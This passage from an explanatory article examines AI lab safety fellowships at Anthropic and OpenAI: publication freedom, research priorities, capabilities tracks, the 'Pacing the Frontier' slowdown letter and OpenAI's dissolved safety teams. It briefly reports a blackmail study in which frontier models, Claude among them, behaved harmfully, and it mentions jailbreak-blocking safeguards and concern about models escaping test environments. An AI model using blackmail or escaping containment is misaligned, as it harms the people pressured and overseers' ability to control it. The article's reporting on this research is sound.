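of memory, which fits on one high-end chip. Tracing circuits needs more memory than that, but a former fellow could rent what they need by the hour. If it cost $5 an hour, 100 hours would cost $500.

Open weights also let people contest a lab's results. The Chicago researchers who argued that subliminal learning depends on a training shortcut had to retrain a whole model to check, but they didn't need Anthropic's permission. A former fellow who came to doubt their own paper could do the same. If the paper were about a closed model, the fellow could only recheck it if the company kept that version available.

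All this depends on companies continuing to release capable open models. Anthropic has been wary of them. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from that summer by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but also said that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". An Anthropic fellow who wanted to show that open release makes AI safer would be using open models to argue against the company's emphasis on misuse. It's unclear whether anyone has proposed such a project.

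### What the terms allow

Anthropic's calls for applications and OpenAI's announcement contain no rules on who owns a fellow's work, what a fellow must keep secret, or whether the company reviews papers before publication. The contracts fellows sign presumably do. Without seeing them, outsiders can't tell whether either company could delay or block a paper.

Both companies want fellows to produce something public, so they must expect to allow most publications. Some of the Anthropic fellows who haven't published probably haven't finished, and some projects will have failed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it held any papers back.

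A MATS fellow with a lab-employed mentor may have to follow two organisations' rules. Even if MATS lets the fellow publish, the mentor probably needs the employer's clearance to be named as an author. The fellow could publish alone, but would lose a well-known co-author and perhaps some goodwill.

There is some evidence that lab employees have felt unable to speak freely. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in a letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous and that the signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk. Fellows may be freer to criticise a lab than those employees were, because a company has less reason to silence someone who never saw its internal systems, though that lack of access also makes the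 lab's practices hard to investigate.

Even a fellow who can publish freely may not change what a company does. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, points out that fellows typically have no direct authority over product releases. OpenAI gave no details about how fellows' findings would enter its decisions. At Anthropic, at least one fellow's work did have an effect. The fellow's method for blocking new jailbreaks became a key part of the company's ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it puts on models it considers more dangerous. But that result presumably made it easier to release a model, and a finding that Anthropic shouldn't release one would be a harder test of whether fellows can influence its decisions.

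### What the priority lists leave out

OpenAI lists seven priority areas for its fellowship: safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy-preserving safety methods, oversight of AI agents, and severe misuse. Anthropic's safety areas are scalable oversight, robustness and control, model organisms, interpretability, security, and model welfare. Neither list includes slowing AI development, criticising the company's policies, or doing theoretical work that might take years.

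Leaving a topic off the list doesn't forbid it. OpenAI adds "among others" to its list, and "ethics" could cover many topics. But an applicant who wants to work on an unlisted topic has to persuade the people who choose fellows, and then find a mentor who knows and cares about the subject. Theoretical work has a further disadvantage, because OpenAI is especially interested in empirical work and Anthropic's fellows do empirical projects. Someone with a purely mathematical question would probably struggle to get in even if nobody at the company minded the likely answer.

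Anthropic may be letting its fellows do more policy research. In a September notice to students, the engineering school USC Viterbi (2026) lists five tracks in Anthropic's fellowship programme, including one on economics and policy. A fellow in that track might study how governments could slow AI development, though the notice gives no examples of projects.

Programmes outside the labs offer clearer routes to such questions. Fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) do a governance project "of their choice", according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025). For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS advertised mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and also from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who has compared possible plans for handling rapid AI progress, including slower ones. An applicant who wants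 to study a slowdown can therefore find a supervisor, but probably has to choose the right stream or programme before applying. Finding one would be much harder for someone who became interested in the question halfway through a lab mentor's stream.

### Anthropic's tracks beyond safety

Anthropic's fellowship now includes work on making its models more capable. In a March 2026 posting, Anthropic said it had designed the programme to "accelerate AI safety research" and foster research talent. By July it had expanded the programme to other teams, with tracks in reinforcement learning and in machine learning systems. In the reinforcement learning posting, Anthropic says the purpose is to foster "AI research and engineering talent" and no longer includes safety research in that statement, though it still asks for people who want AI to be safe and beneficial.

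Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well on tasks, which researchers call environments. Anthropic says fellows in this track may create environments that improve Claude's capabilities in their own field of expertise, build environments for safety-related tasks, or study how models generalise. *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, WFH.team's copy of the posting for January 2027, also gives examples from the systems track, such as simulating the chips that run AI models. Fellows there might also build infrastructure for other fellows' projects, which could help safety research as much as any other work.

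Anthropic itself calls some of this work "capabilities-focused". In the July posting, it said that its partner Constellation supports fellows working on safety and security, while Anthropic directly supports those working on capabilities. All applicants used the same portal, and Anthropic considered them for every track by default. It planned to separate the applications, and the January posting has its own application form and a workspace in San Francisco instead of Berkeley and London.

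Separate applications should make it easier for people who object to capabilities work to avoid it. But the expansion also makes Anthropic's total of more than 200 fellows harder to interpret, because if that total includes people on capabilities projects, Anthropic has trained fewer safety researchers than it suggests. Some of Anthropic's fellows will now start in capabilities work, which people worried MATS alumni would drift into.

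### Unwelcome results about models

Labs let fellows publish unflattering results about the labs' own models. The blackmail study found harmful behaviour in Anthropic's models as well as its rivals', and Anthropic still advertises the study to fellowship applicants.

This is good evidence that an Anthropic fellow can make Claude look bad, but much weaker evidence that a fellow can make Anthropic look bad. A study in which everyone's models misbehave doesn't single Anthropic out, and it supports the company's view that alignment is a serious problem and needs more research. A fellow who wanted to check whether Anthropic had ever released a model despite worrying test results would need internal records and a mentor willing to supervise an investigation of their own colleagues.

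### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement about slowing AI development. They were mainly worried that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then become too fast to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

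The letter started with 1,134 signatories, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 533 of them from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Many people who mentor fellows signed, including Nanda, Krakovna, Perez, Hubinger, Bowman and Cloud. Joshua Engels signed as a research scientist at Google, so his MATS stream probably has a lab-employed mentor after all.

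Some signatories went well beyond the letter in comments that the blogger thezvi collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Habryka's claim that lab researchers drastically understate the danger doesn't fit all of them.

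Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was still too soft. Its signatories warn in the opening line that a good future "is not guaranteed", while he says experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He also suspected that "emerging risks" would make readers think of models escaping from test environments, while many signatories had human extinction in mind. thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it because it let more people sign. If that's right, lab employees can raise the subject publicly, but they get more support from colleagues when they put it mildly. A mentor might likewise advise a fellow to word a paper mildly.

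The letter is a poor test of whether employees can oppose their employers. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it by the day after it came out. Companies also have a commercial reason to like it because, as Nolan explains, a lab that slows down alone could fall behind less cautious rivals, so labs want rules that slow everyone down at once. The signatories also disagree among themselves, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. A letter asking Anthropic to stop training its next model would be a much better test of what its employees feel free to say.

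Most employees didn't sign. Using headcounts from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask estimated that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many of the rest may not have seen the letter or may have disagreed with it, so these shares don't show that people were afraid. The anonymous signatures are more interesting. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, or

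267 ÷ 1,134 ≈ 0.24

or 24%. Some may simply value their privacy, and some may not have known that their employer would endorse the letter. But if people with permanent jobs are reluctant to be named, fellows hoping for a job offer may be more reluctant still.

Signing a letter is also much easier than spending four months on a project. A chief scientist can sign without anyone's reference, whereas a fellow needs a mentor's time throughout and often a recommendation at the end. We would learn more from whether fellowships start offering projects on the tools requested in the letter, such as ways to verify that every lab has slowed down. Anthropic supported the letter, but its current call for applications doesn't include such tools among its safety research areas. Only about ten weeks have passed, so the company may still be working out what it wants. If its fellows are designing verification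 methods next year, that would be fairly strong evidence that it welcomes research on slowing down.

### The dispute over OpenAI's launch

OpenAI announced its fellowship on 6 April 2026, a few hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* mainly criticizes this timing. The magazine had reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. When its reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a representative replied, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like, a thing." One of the reporters, Ronan Farrow, pointed out the timing on social media.

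The timing is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. The fellowship already had dates, an application form and a workspace at Constellation, so OpenAI must have been planning it before the article appeared. But the reporters had been in contact with the company, so it probably knew an article was coming and could have timed the announcement accordingly. OpenAI doesn't seem to have commented on the timing. The Next Web said the company hadn't publicly responded to the investigation's specific claims, though thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, mentions that chief executive Sam Altman replied to the article that week.

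Tech Brew reports that the investigation also drew on memos by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and over 200 pages of notes by Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main competitor. Both had fallen out with OpenAI's leadership, so the investigation's judgements of Altman should be treated with caution, but the evidence for the team closures doesn't depend on these memos or notes.

OpenAI's team closures probably matter more to fellows than the date of the announcement. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of its compute over four years, then dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He is now at Anthropic, which lists him as a potential mentor for its fellows. OpenAI also closed its AGI-readiness team in October 2024, when team leader Miles Brundage left, and its mission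 alignment team in February 2026.

OpenAI still has safety researchers, some of whom mentor at MATS. But it has lost several senior people who were well placed to supervise research on awkward questions, such as whether the company is ready for the systems it is building. The Next Web argues that the fellowship directs outsiders towards safety work at a distance from the company instead of rebuilding its internal teams. That distance could give fellows more independence, but their mentors still work for OpenAI.

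OpenAI was due to notify successful applicants by 25 July, and the fellowship has been running for about three weeks. The company doesn't seem to have announced who the fellows are or what they are working on, so readers can't yet check whether any are studying OpenAI's own decisions.
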